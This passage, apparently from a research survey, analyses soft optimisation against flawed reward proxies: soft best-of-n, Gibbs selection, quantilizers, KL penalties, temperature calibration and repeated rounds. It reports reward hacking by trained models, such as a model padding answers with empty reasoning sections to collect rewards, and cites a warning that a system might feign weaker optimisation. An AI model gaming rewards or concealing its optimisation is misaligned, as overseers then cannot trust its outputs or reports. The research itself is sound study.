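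With best-of-n and best-of-Poisson, true value rose and then fell as the number of draws grew. The design guaranteed this single peak, since true value changes direction only once as the score rises, so the peak is less informative than the size of the gain from softening. When the top 5% of scores were wrong and there were about 50 draws or more, soft best-of-n at its best temperature achieved about 10% more true value than best-of-n with the same number of draws. At 50 draws, there is a 92% chance that at least one response comes from the faulty 5%, and best-of-n then always picks one of those.

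In the second test, the proxies' faults arose without being built in. The researchers used an established reward model, AlpacaRM, as the "gold" model and treated its scores as the true values. AlpacaRM labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers trained small proxy models (44 million parameters) on between 10,000 and 80,000 of these pairs, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong. The data contained 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the proxies scored the responses to 800 of those prompts. In runs where best-of-n over-optimised, soft best-of-n at a well-chosen temperature reached the peak true value and avoided the decline. In runs where the proxy was misleading throughout, the best choice was λ = 0, which means no selection.

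These comparisons favour soft best-of-n because ordinary output and best-of-n are both special cases of it, so at its best temperature it can't do worse than either with the same n. Khalaf and colleagues also needed true scores to find that temperature with their tuning algorithm, HedgeTune. In the second test, best-of-n with a well-chosen n also avoided the decline.

### A strong and a weak reward model

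Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, ask when softening should help. They convert both proxy score and true value to ranks between 0 and 1. Regret is the shortfall from always giving a truly best answer. Let C_U be one divided by the base probability of the answers with the top proxy score, and C_V the same for the answers with the highest true value. They measure the proxy's error by

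T_λ = (1/λ)·ln E_P[exp(λX²)],

which equals the mean squared error when λ is close to zero and rises towards the largest squared error as λ grows. Their bound is

regret ≤ √T_λ·(√C_U + √C_V) + √(2·ln(1 + (C_U − 1)/n)) + ln(C_V)/λ.

The first term is the harm from the proxy's errors, the second falls as n grows, and the third is the loss from softening. Best-of-n has no third term, but its first term includes the proxy's worst error anywhere. According to the bound, softening helps when the proxy's worst error is much larger than its typical error.

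However, a rule with a smaller upper bound on regret isn't necessarily better. Suppose 1% of ordinary answers tie for the highest true value, and the proxy is perfect except for one answer in a million, which it overrates by 0.8, enough to tie with the best. With unlimited draws, the upper bound for best-of-n is 16, which is useless because regret can't exceed 1. The bound for soft best-of-n at λ = 10 is 0.62. Yet best-of-n would pick the bad answer only once in 10,000 times, so its actual regret is below 0.0001, compared with about 0.10 for soft best-of-n. Even the bound of 0.62 guarantees a true value of only 0.38, which is below the 0.5 average for ordinary output.

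Aminian and colleagues had a one-billion-parameter model, Olmo 2, answer prompts from a safety data set, and another language model judged how harmless the selected answers were. They drew up to 256 answers per prompt. With a weak reward model, Beaver, best-of-n got worse at large n, and softening reduced the decline. However, the harmlessness scores all lay between about 0.48 and 0.52, so both effects were small. With a strong reward model, ArmoRM, the scores ranged from about 0.50 to 0.85. They report over-optimisation only for the weak model. In their theory, best-of-n is the better choice when the proxy is accurate, because softening then passes over good answers for no benefit.

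### When the truth is another model

Most experiments on over-optimisation measure true quality with a second model, called the gold model, because human judgements are expensive. A bad answer that both the proxy and the gold model score highly therefore counts as a success. When the gold model also labels the proxy's training data, the labels are correct by definition, apart from any noise the researchers add, so the experiment excludes the mistakes that all human raters share. Such experiments can show how a proxy fails to learn the gold model's preferences, but not what happens when the source of the labels is itself wrong. Tests with checkable answers avoid this problem but cover a narrower range of tasks.

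Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, ran two tests of that kind. Their rule draws an answer with probability proportional to P(y)^α·exp(λU(y)). Raising α above 1, which they call tempering, shifts probability towards the base model's most likely answers, and λ tilts the result towards the proxy as usual. For an ensemble, the rule multiplies the probabilities from several models, each raised to its own power.

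The first test used ScienceQA, a set of illustrated science questions with two to five possible answers. With so few options, the researchers could compute the Gibbs probabilities exactly. They built artificial proxies that favoured the right answer at a chosen rate, and fitted α and λ on 200 questions with known answers. With α fixed at 1 and λ not allowed to be negative, accuracy fell smoothly to the base model's 63.4% as the proxy got worse. The fitted λ reached zero once the proxy was right 40% of the time or less, roughly the rate of random guessing. Following the proxy alone would have reduced accuracy to the proxy's own level. A well-chosen temperature therefore protected against a bad proxy in this test, but choosing it required the 200 known answers.

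The second test used an ensemble of four small language models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. One model wrote up to 200 answers, all four scored them, and the researchers fitted the weights for combining their scores on 200 solved problems. They then compared drawing an answer at random, as in soft best-of-n, with taking the answer with the highest combined score. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over 20 to 200 draws. The last column gives the best result among the simple best-of-n baselines, which scored answers with either one model or the unweighted sum of all four models' scores.

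| Model writing the answers | Ordinary output | Ensemble, random draw | Ensemble, top score | Best-of-n baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 43.7 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 59.4 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 44.1 | 64.2 | 66.0 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 63.6 | 76.1 | 76.9 | 75.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 | 84.5 |

Taking the top score beat the random draw with all four models, by between 0.4 and 2.6 points. Once the developers had corrected the score, the random draw only added noise. A simple model from the same paper shows why. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the right one's lead in log odds is Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Taking the higher-scoring answer is then right 84% of the time, compared with about 70% for a random draw. Combining four such models would raise the 84% to 98% if their errors were independent, but only to 90% if their errors had a correlation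 of 0.5.

### A robot with a faulty simulator

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested soft best-of-n on a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. At each step, the model proposed up to 75 short movements in a simulated environment. A second simulator predicted the outcome of each and scored it for safety and progress. The researchers deliberately added faults to this second simulator, so they knew the true result of every choice.

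More proposals gave the faulty simulator more chances to be wrong. In one analysis, a rule that rejected every movement predicted to be unsafe still picked 95 unsafe movements when choosing among 5 proposals, and 161 when choosing among 75. The next table shows how often the robot completed its task safely, over 60 tasks with ten attempts each. For each fault, the table includes only the temperature that Khattar and colleagues highlight, out of the four tested.

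| Fault in the simulator | No selection | Best-of-75 | Soft best-of-75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 43.8% | 48.7% | 53.0% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 43.8% | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Noise in object positions | 43.8% | 44.5% | 45.8% |

The largest gains are just over four points, or about one and a half standard errors if the attempts are independent, and choosing the temperature after seeing the results exaggerates them somewhat. The softest setting lost most of the benefit of selection, and no single temperature was best for every fault. Best-of-75 with a perfect simulator achieved only 49.8%, less than soft selection with either kind of faulty arm. If this difference isn't due to chance, softening must be correcting for something other than the simulator's faults. It may be correcting for the score itself, which covers only the next five control steps and is therefore a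 flawed guide to finishing the task.

### The case for simply choosing n well

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that best-of-n is optimal without softening if n is well chosen. They measure success by win rate, the chance that the selected answer is better than an ordinary one, and assume that the proxy usually ranks two ordinary answers correctly. Best-of-n still over-optimises when n is too large, so they also propose a variant that penalises probability ratios above a chosen cap M, and they prove that its performance doesn't decay as n grows.

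This result agrees with the three-type example and with the tests of InferenceTimePessimism, the chi-squared method, in which best-of-n did about as well when n was well chosen. But win rate measures only how often an answer is worse, not by how much. An exploit worth −10 lowers the win rate no more than an answer that loses narrowly to every ordinary one, so the result offers little reassurance that rare but very bad answers are avoided.

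### KL penalties in training: the 2022 experiments

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) introduced the gold-model design that later work copied. The researchers treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on that model's labels. They then used each proxy to select outputs by best-of-n, or to train a language model of 1.2 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself.

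Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain in gold score followed simple curves:

best-of-n: d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·ln d),

where a and b depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The researchers fitted this curve on samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000 answers, about 10 nats from the starting model. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores. A larger language model gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

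Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score. The same number of nats therefore represents different amounts of optimisation under the two methods, so a safe limit for one can't be applied to the other.

Most of the training runs had no KL penalty. When the researchers added one, the model reached a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, as theory predicts. But the gold score at that divergence did not measurably improve, so the extra proxy score was essentially all error. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would have. The researchers warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

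### Do developers still use KL penalties?

Whether developers use a KL penalty now depends on the kind of reward. The penalty is still standard when the reward comes from a model trained on human preferences, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Many developers have dropped it when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics. *DAPO* (2025), an influential open training recipe, explains that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. It also replaces the reward model with a check of the final answer, to avoid reward hacking. A survey, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists several other projects that omit the penalty and two that keep it with good results. In one project, Skywork-OR1, the penalty kept the model so close to its starting point that its score on competition mathematics stopped improving. *Not All Tokens Learn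 Alike* (2026) is a more recent example of reasoning training without any KL penalty. Leading companies may train differently from these published recipes.

Studies of reasoning training disagree about what the penalty does:

- In *APO* (2025), which trained models on images and text, removing the penalty made reasoning improve faster at first, but performance later declined as the model forgot earlier knowledge. It also did worse on general tests.
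- In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training without the penalty easily collapsed, and a penalty weight of only 0.0001 prevented this.
- *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) found little difference with or without the penalty under three training methods.
- *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty, partly to limit overfitting to spurious rewards, but periodically resets the reference model so that the model can keep improving.

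These studies mostly concern stability and forgetting, so they provide little evidence on whether the penalty limits over-optimisation. A weight of 0.0001 corresponds to λ = 10,000, where a difference of 0.01 in reward changes the ideal odds between two answers by a factor of e^100. The ideal Gibbs distribution is then almost the same as plain maximisation. A penalty this weak may steady training, but it can't protect against a faulty reward in the way the theory describes. Checkable rewards can be faulty too. In the same visual-spatial project, the model learned to earn the reward for correct formatting with an empty reasoning section. When the developers added a reward for length, the model padded its answers with more empty sections.

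*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defends the penalty for a different reason. If every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong one 0, many different models achieve the maximum reward, including one that always gives the same correct answer. Gibbs selection preserves the variety of correct answers because they all earn the same reward and so keep the relative odds they had under P.

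Other methods may also work better than a KL penalty against reward hacking. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that dropping the penalty is risky when a reward model or a language model is the judge. In one of their runs, a small model learned mathematics from a judge that was given the correct answer. The true reward still collapsed, at the same time as the training gradient grew sharply. Their method penalises large gradients, which steers training away from narrow peaks in the proxy score, where they expect the proxy to be least accurate. They report that it worked better than a KL penalty with a reward model, with rule-based rewards and with a language model as judge. Their theory doesn't cover a proxy that is wrong over a broad, flat region.

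In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) correct the proxy instead of restraining the training. They treat training as exact Gibbs selection and ask which outputs experts should label before it begins. In their simplest example, one output in a thousand is bad, with a true value of −1 but a proxy score of 1. Good outputs have a true value and a proxy score of 0. The proxy's mean squared error on the model's output before training is only 0.004, yet at λ = 10 the trained model gives bad outputs 96% of the time.

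Labels on ordinary output would rarely reveal this fault, so Dandapanthula and colleagues sample from the model that training on the uncorrected judge would produce, giving extra weight to its rarer outputs. If there are 1,000 different bad outputs, labelling about 20,000 outputs sampled this way is enough to find all of them with 95% probability. In experiments on writing clinical notes and on sycophancy, correcting the judge with labels on these samples reduced reward hacking, while correcting it with labels on ordinary output did not.

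## Can the temperature be set without knowing the true value?

A developer can set how far Gibbs selection moves from ordinary output without knowing the true value. But every method for choosing a good distance needs either a sample of true values or a bound on the proxy's error.

### The score has no natural scale

Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten, so a value such as λ = 5 is meaningful only if the units of the score are known. This is a bigger problem if the units differ between prompts, as they may with a reward model. Developers usually train reward models on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so the gap between two scores reflects how consistently raters prefer one answer, not how much the difference matters. Nearly all raters might prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to one with it, but split evenly between an answer with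 the correct drug dose and one with a slightly wrong dose. Khalaf and colleagues used a single prompt in one of their tests to keep the scores comparable.

Suppose scores are Gaussian under P, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on one prompt and 3 on another. At λ = 1, selection raises the average score by half a standard deviation on the first prompt and moves the distribution 0.125 nats from P. On the second, it raises the average by three standard deviations and moves the distribution 4.5 nats.

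The simplest remedy is to divide each prompt's scores by their standard deviation. This assumes that one standard deviation represents about the same difference in quality on every prompt. If all the ordinary answers to a prompt are about equally good, their scores differ mostly because of noise, and dividing by a small standard deviation makes that noise count as much as real differences do on other prompts. Ranks, which keep the density cap close to λ, have the same drawback because they run from 0 to 1 on every prompt.

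A developer can also fix the KL divergence and solve for the inverse temperature λ. *Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Feedforward Neural Networks* treats a limit on this divergence as a measure of computing resources, and *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) chooses λ so that the limit holds. Finding λ is easy because the divergence grows at the rate λ·Var_λ(U) and so never falls as λ rises. Multiplying the scores by ten reduces λ to a tenth of its previous value.

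A KL budget assumes that the same distance from P is equally safe on every prompt. In the three-type example of ordinary options, good options and rare exploits with a true value of −10, the best temperature corresponds to a budget of about 0.18 nats and gives an average true value of 0.18. If the exploits' proxy score is 20 instead of 2, the same budget gives λ = 0.21 and the average true value falls to −0.46.

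### Calibrating on a sample of true scores

HedgeTune, the tuning algorithm of Khalaf and colleagues, uses the fact that true value stops rising where its covariance with the score reaches zero. For Gibbs selection on ranks, it works as follows:

1. Collect a set of ordinary answers, each with a proxy score and a true score. The developer does this once.
2. Replace each proxy score by its rank, from 0 to 1.
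3. For a trial value of λ, weight each answer by exp(λ × rank) and compute the weighted covariance of rank and true score.
4. Raise λ if the covariance is positive, lower it if negative, and repeat until it is close to zero.

Suppose an answer's true value equals its rank, except in the top 5%, where it is 0. The covariance is positive at λ = 2 and negative at λ = 8, so the program tries 5, then 3.5, and converges to about 4.55. At that λ, the average true value is 0.59, compared with 0.45 for ordinary output and 0.33 at λ = 20. For soft best-of-n, the program simulates batches of n draws and uses the covariance within each batch. It never needs the language model's probabilities.

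The search assumes that average true value has a single peak as λ varies. The counterexamples to the theorem showed that it can have several, so plotting average true value over a range of λ, using the same weights, is safer. The estimates also become less precise as λ rises, because a few top answers carry most of the weight. At λ = 50, a thousand calibration answers give only about as much precision as forty equally weighted ones.

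True scores are expensive, so Khalaf and colleagues suggest taking them from a language model acting as judge or from a larger reward model. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the proxy score, they add noise to the calibration but don't bias it. If the judge tends to overrate the same answers as the proxy, the chosen λ is too high, and true value is already falling when the covariance between the judge's scores and the proxy reaches zero.

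The table applies the same search to the raw scores of the three-type example. When the judge overlooks an exploit, it scores the exploit 2, as the proxy does.

| Situation | λ chosen | Average true value | Ordinary output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge always right | 1.38 | 0.18 | 0.089 |
| Judge overlooks half the exploits | 2.08 | 0.087 | 0.089 |
| Judge overlooks every exploit | no limit | falls to −10 | 0.089 |
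| Judge right, but exploits later become ten times as common | 1.38 | −0.83 | −0.001 |

In this example, using a judge that catches only half the exploits eliminates the entire gain from selection. Even a perfect judge can do as badly as one that misses every exploit if the calibration set is too small. A small set may contain no exploits, in which case the covariance never reaches zero and the search returns the strongest selection available.

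In the last row, users or a model update have introduced new exploits since calibration. The average proxy score rises from 0.32 to 0.49, so anyone monitoring it would think the system had improved. Calibration therefore has to be repeated, with fresh true scores for the answers the system now selects.

A developer who applies λ when choosing among finished answers can at least lower it as soon as someone finds an exploit, without having to retrain the model as they would if λ had been used in training. Gans similarly argues for keeping preferences out of training when objectives may change, though he thinks building them in can be better when users can't easily work out the right decision.

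### Setting the strength from a bound on the error

In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Gillen (2023) proposes deriving the strength of selection from how well the proxy performs on new, ordinary data. His system gives each option a probability distribution over its true value, not a single score. The penalty for an option is −ln of the probability density that the system gave to its true value, so a confident mistake gets a large penalty. By testing the system on labelled options not used in training, a developer can get a generalisation bound, which is a number B that, with high probability, the average penalty under P won't exceed.

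If selection has a density cap of M, the average penalty after selection is at most

M(B + C) − C,

where C is a constant large enough to make the penalty plus C non-negative. This is the quantilizer's guarantee, with the penalty in place of a hidden cost. Gillen then considers every assignment of true values that satisfies the bound and picks the rule with the best worst case. The result is often a quantilizer, and selection gets stronger as the bound gets tighter.

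A simpler version of the idea gives a formula for λ. Suppose scores are uniform between 0 and 1, the proxy never underrates an option and the average error under P is at most k. Gibbs selection then guarantees a true value of about

1 − 1/λ − kλ,

which is highest at λ = 1/√k. With k = 0.005, λ should be about 14. To double λ safely, the developer has to cut the average error to a quarter.

The amount of labelled data limits how large a λ can be justified. If errors lie between 0 and 1, finding none in 500 ordinary outputs justifies a λ of about 13, with 95% confidence. Justifying λ = 100 would take 30,000 outputs without an error.

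Bounds from theory alone can be much looser. Gillen cites one that limits a digit classifier's error rate to about 16%, when the estimated rate is 1.8%. A bound nine times too high would reduce λ to a third of the value that the proxy's actual error justifies.

Gillen also notes that people can label only outcomes they can evaluate, and that the bound gives no useful information about situations that never occur in the labelled data. He adds that strong selection requires near-certainty about true value, so the method would severely restrict what a system can do until methods for learning values improve. He also warns that a trained system might pretend to optimise less strongly than it does.

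The comments on *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* raise the practical worry that developers will always be tempted to allow slightly more optimisation, since each small increase seems harmless. Gillen agrees, but hopes that a value derived from theory will be less tempting to adjust than one chosen by hand. I think that is optimistic, given how much the bound would reduce capability.

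Another commenter objects that almost any penalty on strong selection is optimal for some worst-case problem, so proving optimality achieves little. The important question is which worst-case problem matches the one developers face. Gillen answers that his does, because its bound can come from measurement instead of guesswork. This is an advantage over picking λ by hand, but only for the kinds of error that appear in the labelled sample.

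### Why randomise at all?

There is a more basic objection to Gibbs selection, which applies at any temperature:

1. A system can form an estimate of each option's true value from the proxy score and everything else it knows.
2. These estimates are calibrated, so that options with an estimate of 0.7 really are worth 0.7 on average, and likewise at every other level.
3. The designer wants the highest possible average true value.
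4. The average under a random rule is a weighted average of the estimates, so it can't exceed the highest one.
5. The system should therefore always take the option with the highest estimate.

This argument relies on the fact, noted in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015), that expected utility is linear in the choice probabilities, so some deterministic choice is always optimal. On this view, randomness is at best a substitute for modelling the error. In the three-type example, a designer who knew that a score of 2 indicates an exploit would always pick a good option and get a true value of 1, whereas the best temperature achieves 0.18.

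The argument is valid, so the dispute is about whether a real system could have such estimates. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski doubts that it could, because a program's probability distribution is much simpler than the world and nobody can be sure that it includes the truth. Checking estimates against results can correct a steady bias, but it gives little assurance about extreme values that the system has rarely encountered. An estimate of true value is also a proxy score, so maximising it favours options that it overrates.

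Making the beliefs very broad doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a system gives a probability of 0.4 to the correct account of what people value and 0.6 to a wrong one. Option A is worth 0 by the correct account and 1 by the wrong one, while option B is worth 0.55 by both. The system picks A, which is actually worthless, because its expected value is 0.6. Demski points out that an account with a probability below one half isn't guaranteed any consideration.

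Demski concedes that plausible accounts should overlap, since they all fit the same evidence. But they overlap mainly on ordinary options and disagree widely on unusual ones, so a powerful optimiser can find options that score extremely well by most accounts and terribly by the rest. One commenter replies that a sensible system would respond to such disagreement by asking its overseers first. Demski answers that asking uses resources and has diminishing returns, so the system will eventually stop asking and maximise under whatever uncertainty is left.

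The other reply is that spreading probability can be the best response to a worst-case error, as the floor on true value showed. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, reach the same result by treating the KL-penalised objective as a game. The agent commits to its probabilities, then an imaginary adversary reduces the reward of each option and incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with the reduction. Gibbs selection is the agent's best strategy in this game.

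In a simple example, two answers are equally likely under P, their scores are 1 and 0, and the error X can be anything that satisfies E_P[exp(X)] ≤ 1. The average true value of the chosen answer can be as low as 0.31 if the system always picks the higher-scoring answer, and as low as 0.50 if it ignores the scores. Gibbs selection at λ = 1 picks the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time and guarantees an average true value of at least 0.62.

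This argument is good when something responds to the selection rule, such as people who write answers to exploit it. But a trained reward model's errors don't change with the developer's choice of λ. For such errors, the game justifies randomising only if the designer cares about the worst case and not just the average. Demski sees nothing wrong with that, because a guarantee that must hold for every possible error naturally takes the form of a game against an adversary. The designer still has to choose which adversary to assume, however. Ortega and Lee show that with no penalty the adversary has no power, and that other penalties correspond to other adversaries.

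### Confidence in evidence, or the cost of computation

Many researchers use the Gibbs formula without assuming that the score is flawed, and they interpret λ differently. In the Bayesian reading, which Fan applies to language models, P is a prior, exp(λU) acts as the likelihood, and λ measures confidence in the evidence. If U(y) is the log-likelihood of some evidence under hypothesis y, then λ = 1 gives Bayes' theorem, λ = 2 counts the evidence twice, and λ = 0.5 gives it half its normal weight.

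A developer could lower λ to express distrust of a proxy, but the Bayesian reading offers no way to calculate by how much. It can even change λ in the wrong direction, because more raters count as more evidence and so raise λ, even if they all share the same mistake. A Bayesian posterior also describes what is probably true, and a further argument is needed to show that a system should act by sampling from it.

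The other reading comes from work on bounded rationality, the study of decisions made with limited resources. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) describes an agent that trades expected utility against the cost of processing information. In the later paper, Ortega and colleagues derive this cost from a simple model of search. The agent draws options at random until it hits a target. If each draw succeeds with probability p, it needs 1/p draws on average, and they set the cost at ln(1/p)/λ. The inverse temperature λ is thus an exchange rate between information and utility. At λ = 10, the cost of finding a one-in-a-thousand option is 0.69 units of utility.

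In this account, U is what the agent really wants, and its choices are random because it can't examine every option. λ rises as the limits on computation loosen, and with no limits the agent simply maximises U. This is a bad way to set λ for a flawed proxy, because loosening those limits makes selection stronger without making the proxy more accurate.

The same framework can model distrust, but through the agent's beliefs about outcomes, not its choice of action. Ortega and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people bet on the colour of a ball drawn from one of two boxes. Most people prefer the box whose mix of colours they know, whichever colour wins. No single belief about the other box's mix explains that preference for every winning colour, but distrust of one's own beliefs could.

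To represent such distrust, an agent can value an uncertain outcome at (1/β)·ln E[exp(βV)] instead of its average. As β goes from minus infinity to infinity, this value goes from that of the worst outcome, through the average, to that of the best. Suppose an option is worth 1 with probability 99% and −10 with probability 1%. Its average value is 0.89, but at β = −1 the formula gives −5.4, and a cautious agent would rather do nothing. The formula can make an agent careful about rare disasters it already considers possible, but it doesn't help with an exploit to which the agent gives no probability. The designer also still has to decide how negative β should be.

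## Does the limit hold over repeated choices and with a flawed starting distribution?

The guarantees above limit how far the distribution of a single choice can move from the base distribution P. These shifts accumulate over many choices, and staying close to P gives little protection if P is unsafe.

### How the limits add up

When a system makes T independent choices, the probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of each choice, so the ratio of new to old probability is also a product. Density caps therefore multiply, while KL divergences add because they are averages of log ratios. Over a hundred choices, a cap of 10 per choice gives a joint cap of 10^100, and a KL divergence of 0.1 nats per choice gives a total of 10 nats.

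Privacy losses also add up when the choices use the same people's data. With 1,000 raters and λ = 100, one rater can change the probability of a single answer by a factor of at most 1.22. If the system picks 50 answers using the same raters, that rater can change the probability of a particular set of 50 by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000.

If total harm is the sum of the harm done at each step, the single-choice guarantee applies to every step, and the total is at most M times what ordinary behaviour would cause. But some harm is irreversible, so the chance of even one exploit matters. At λ = 1.4 in the three-type example (ordinary options, good options and rare exploits), each draw has a 1.2% chance of being an exploit. Over a hundred draws, the chance of at least one exploit is 72%, compared with 9.5% under ordinary behaviour.

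Other harm comes only from a combination of steps. Suppose an assistant writes a sales report every day for thirty days. Under P, half the reports are slightly too optimistic, and those score higher. A quantilizer that picks each report from the top half always picks an optimistic one. Each report is ordinary on its own, but thirty optimistic reports in a row have a probability of about one in a billion under P. If such a run would lead the company into a mistake costing $1 million, the expected loss is about a tenth of a cent under P and $1 million under the quantilizer. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 that chose among whole months of reports could at most double the expected loss under P.

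Selecting whole plans is safer here because it selects much less strongly. To get thirty optimistic reports, the whole-month quantilizer would need a q of one in a billion. So the designer has to set the limit for the whole task, which means each step of a long task can have only a small cap. A total cap of 100 spread evenly over 100 steps allows each step a cap of only 1.047.

Gibbs selection gives the same distribution whether it is applied to each step or to the whole plan if the steps are independent and the plan's score is the sum of the step scores, because exp(λΣU) then splits into one factor per step. The two distributions can differ when an early step affects which scores are available later. In *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, Zhang (2026) considers a rule that judges each token by the average final score the old model would reach after it. This rule matches Gibbs selection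 over whole responses only if the product of the per-token normalising constants is the same for every response.

For example, suppose texts drawn from P begin with A or B equally often. Those that begin with A always score 1, and those that begin with B score 0, except for one in a hundred, which is an exploit that scores 10. At λ = 1, Gibbs selection over whole texts produces the exploit 98% of the time, and the token-by-token rule produces it 29% of the time. The rates differ because the token-by-token rule uses B's average score, which is 0.1, to decide how often to choose B, while selection over whole texts uses B's average of exp(λU), which comes almost entirely from the exploit.

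### Repeated rounds undo the temperature

Suppose a developer applies Gibbs selection, treats the result as the new base distribution and selects again with the same scores. After two rounds, an option's probability is proportional to

P(y)·exp(λU(y))·exp(λU(y)) = P(y)·exp(2λU(y)).

Each further round multiplies by exp(λU(y)) again, so k rounds at λ equal one round at kλ. In the three-type example, with λ = 1.4 in every round:

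| Rounds | Equivalent λ | Chance of an exploit | Average U | Average V | KL from previous round | KL from P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.2% | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 9.7% | 0.78 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 37% | 1.30 | −3.17 | 0.36 | 2.97 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 73% | 1.72 | −6.99 | 0.27 | 5.00 |
| 5 | 7.0 | 92% | 1.92 | −9.08 | 0.12 | 6.23 |

Each round's distribution is at most 0.37 nats from the previous one, and the five divergences sum to 1.27 nats. Yet the final distribution is 6.23 nats from P, which can happen because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. A developer who compared each round only with the previous one would see small and eventually shrinking changes while true value collapsed.

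Quantilizers have the same weakness. If the ranking stays the same, k rounds at q have the same effect as one round at q^k, so three rounds at q = 0.1 leave only the top thousandth, which in this example consists entirely of exploits. To preserve the limit, a developer can keep measuring from the original P or weaken selection each round. With Gibbs selection, the λ values add, so halving λ each round keeps their total below twice the first λ.

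### Training with a moving reference

Some developers reset the reference model during training, so that the KL penalty measures distance from a recent version of the model. Ackermann and colleagues derive the iteration identity for this practice but also report results that it can't explain. They trained language models to summarise online posts, using a larger reward model's scores as the true reward. In one comparison, one model had resets at λ = 3.3 per round and the other kept the original reference at λ = 16.7. After five rounds the identity predicts the same ideal distribution for both. Their proxy scores were similar, but the model trained with resets had a clearly higher true reward.

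With each method tuned, resetting the reference model raised a one-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%. Gradually weakening the penalty without moving the reference model helped less. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the path training takes. Long training within each round seems to keep the model away from narrow peaks in the proxy score, much as their gradient penalty does.

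Resets are not reliably better, though. On a set of general instructions, they did about as well as a fixed penalty for two sizes of model and worse for a third, with a win rate of 49.2% against 52.8%. The identity describes exact Gibbs selection, and a real training run may be far from exact. Success over a few rounds therefore doesn't show that the limit would hold over many more.

The identity also changes if the developer replaces the proxy between rounds. With proxies U₁ to U_k, the final probability is proportional to

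P(y)·exp(λ(U₁(y) + … + U_k(y))),

which is one round at kλ on the average of the proxies. Errors that differ between rounds partly cancel, while shared errors build up. A later proxy that merely stops rewarding an exploit doesn't take away the probability the exploit has already gained. To do that, it has to score the exploit below the alternatives.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied such training over four rounds. In each round they collected new preferences on the latest model's answers, using a large reward model in place of human raters, and trained a new proxy. Over-optimisation tended to decrease from round to round, especially when they trained each proxy on all the preferences collected so far, but some remained after the fourth round. Restarting each round from the original model was robust, while runs with other starting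 points often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. This fits the formula, since restarting removes the earlier proxies from the sum. But the test is loose, because their KL penalty corresponds to λ = 10,000, which is far too weak to act as a serious limit.

Moving references may become more common for practical reasons. When AI agents work on long tasks, some copies are still generating data with an old version of the model while the developer trains a new one. Zhang proposes measuring KL divergence from whichever version generated the data, which removes the need for a separate reference model. The proposal is purely theoretical and aims to keep training stable on out-of-date data. If a developer completed each step for whole responses and then generated new data with the resulting model, the iteration identity would apply exactly, and the penalty would not keep the model near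 its original starting point.

### What the base distribution has to supply

Every guarantee for Gibbs selection and quantilizers is relative to P, so it is only useful if P is both fairly safe and fairly competent.

A quantilizer with a uniform P is usually incompetent. Almost all random sequences of motor commands make a robot twitch harmlessly on the floor. If only one sequence in 10^20 makes coffee, the quantilizer needs a q of about 10^−20 to make coffee reliably, and harmful sequences can then become 10^20 times as likely as under P.

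It also matters whether P is uniform over movements or over outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, distinguish turning a steering wheel at random from driving to a randomly chosen destination. Reaching a random destination takes competent driving, so a uniform distribution over outcomes may include many dangerous plans that random movements would almost never produce.

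### An imitator is not the people it imitates

The usual solution is to train a model to predict what people would do and use it as P. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to such a model doesn't mean staying close to what people would do.

Training makes KL(people‖model) small, so the model rarely gives a low probability to what people do. But safety requires KL(new system‖people) to be small. Suppose people never take a certain harmful action and the model predicts it 0.5% of the time. KL(people‖model) is then only 0.005 nats. A new system that copies the model exactly has zero KL divergence from the model but infinite KL divergence from people.

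Their main theorem suggests that this gap is hard to close. It concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable account of how people behave and gives shorter programs more weight. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take an event that has never happened before but is easy to describe.
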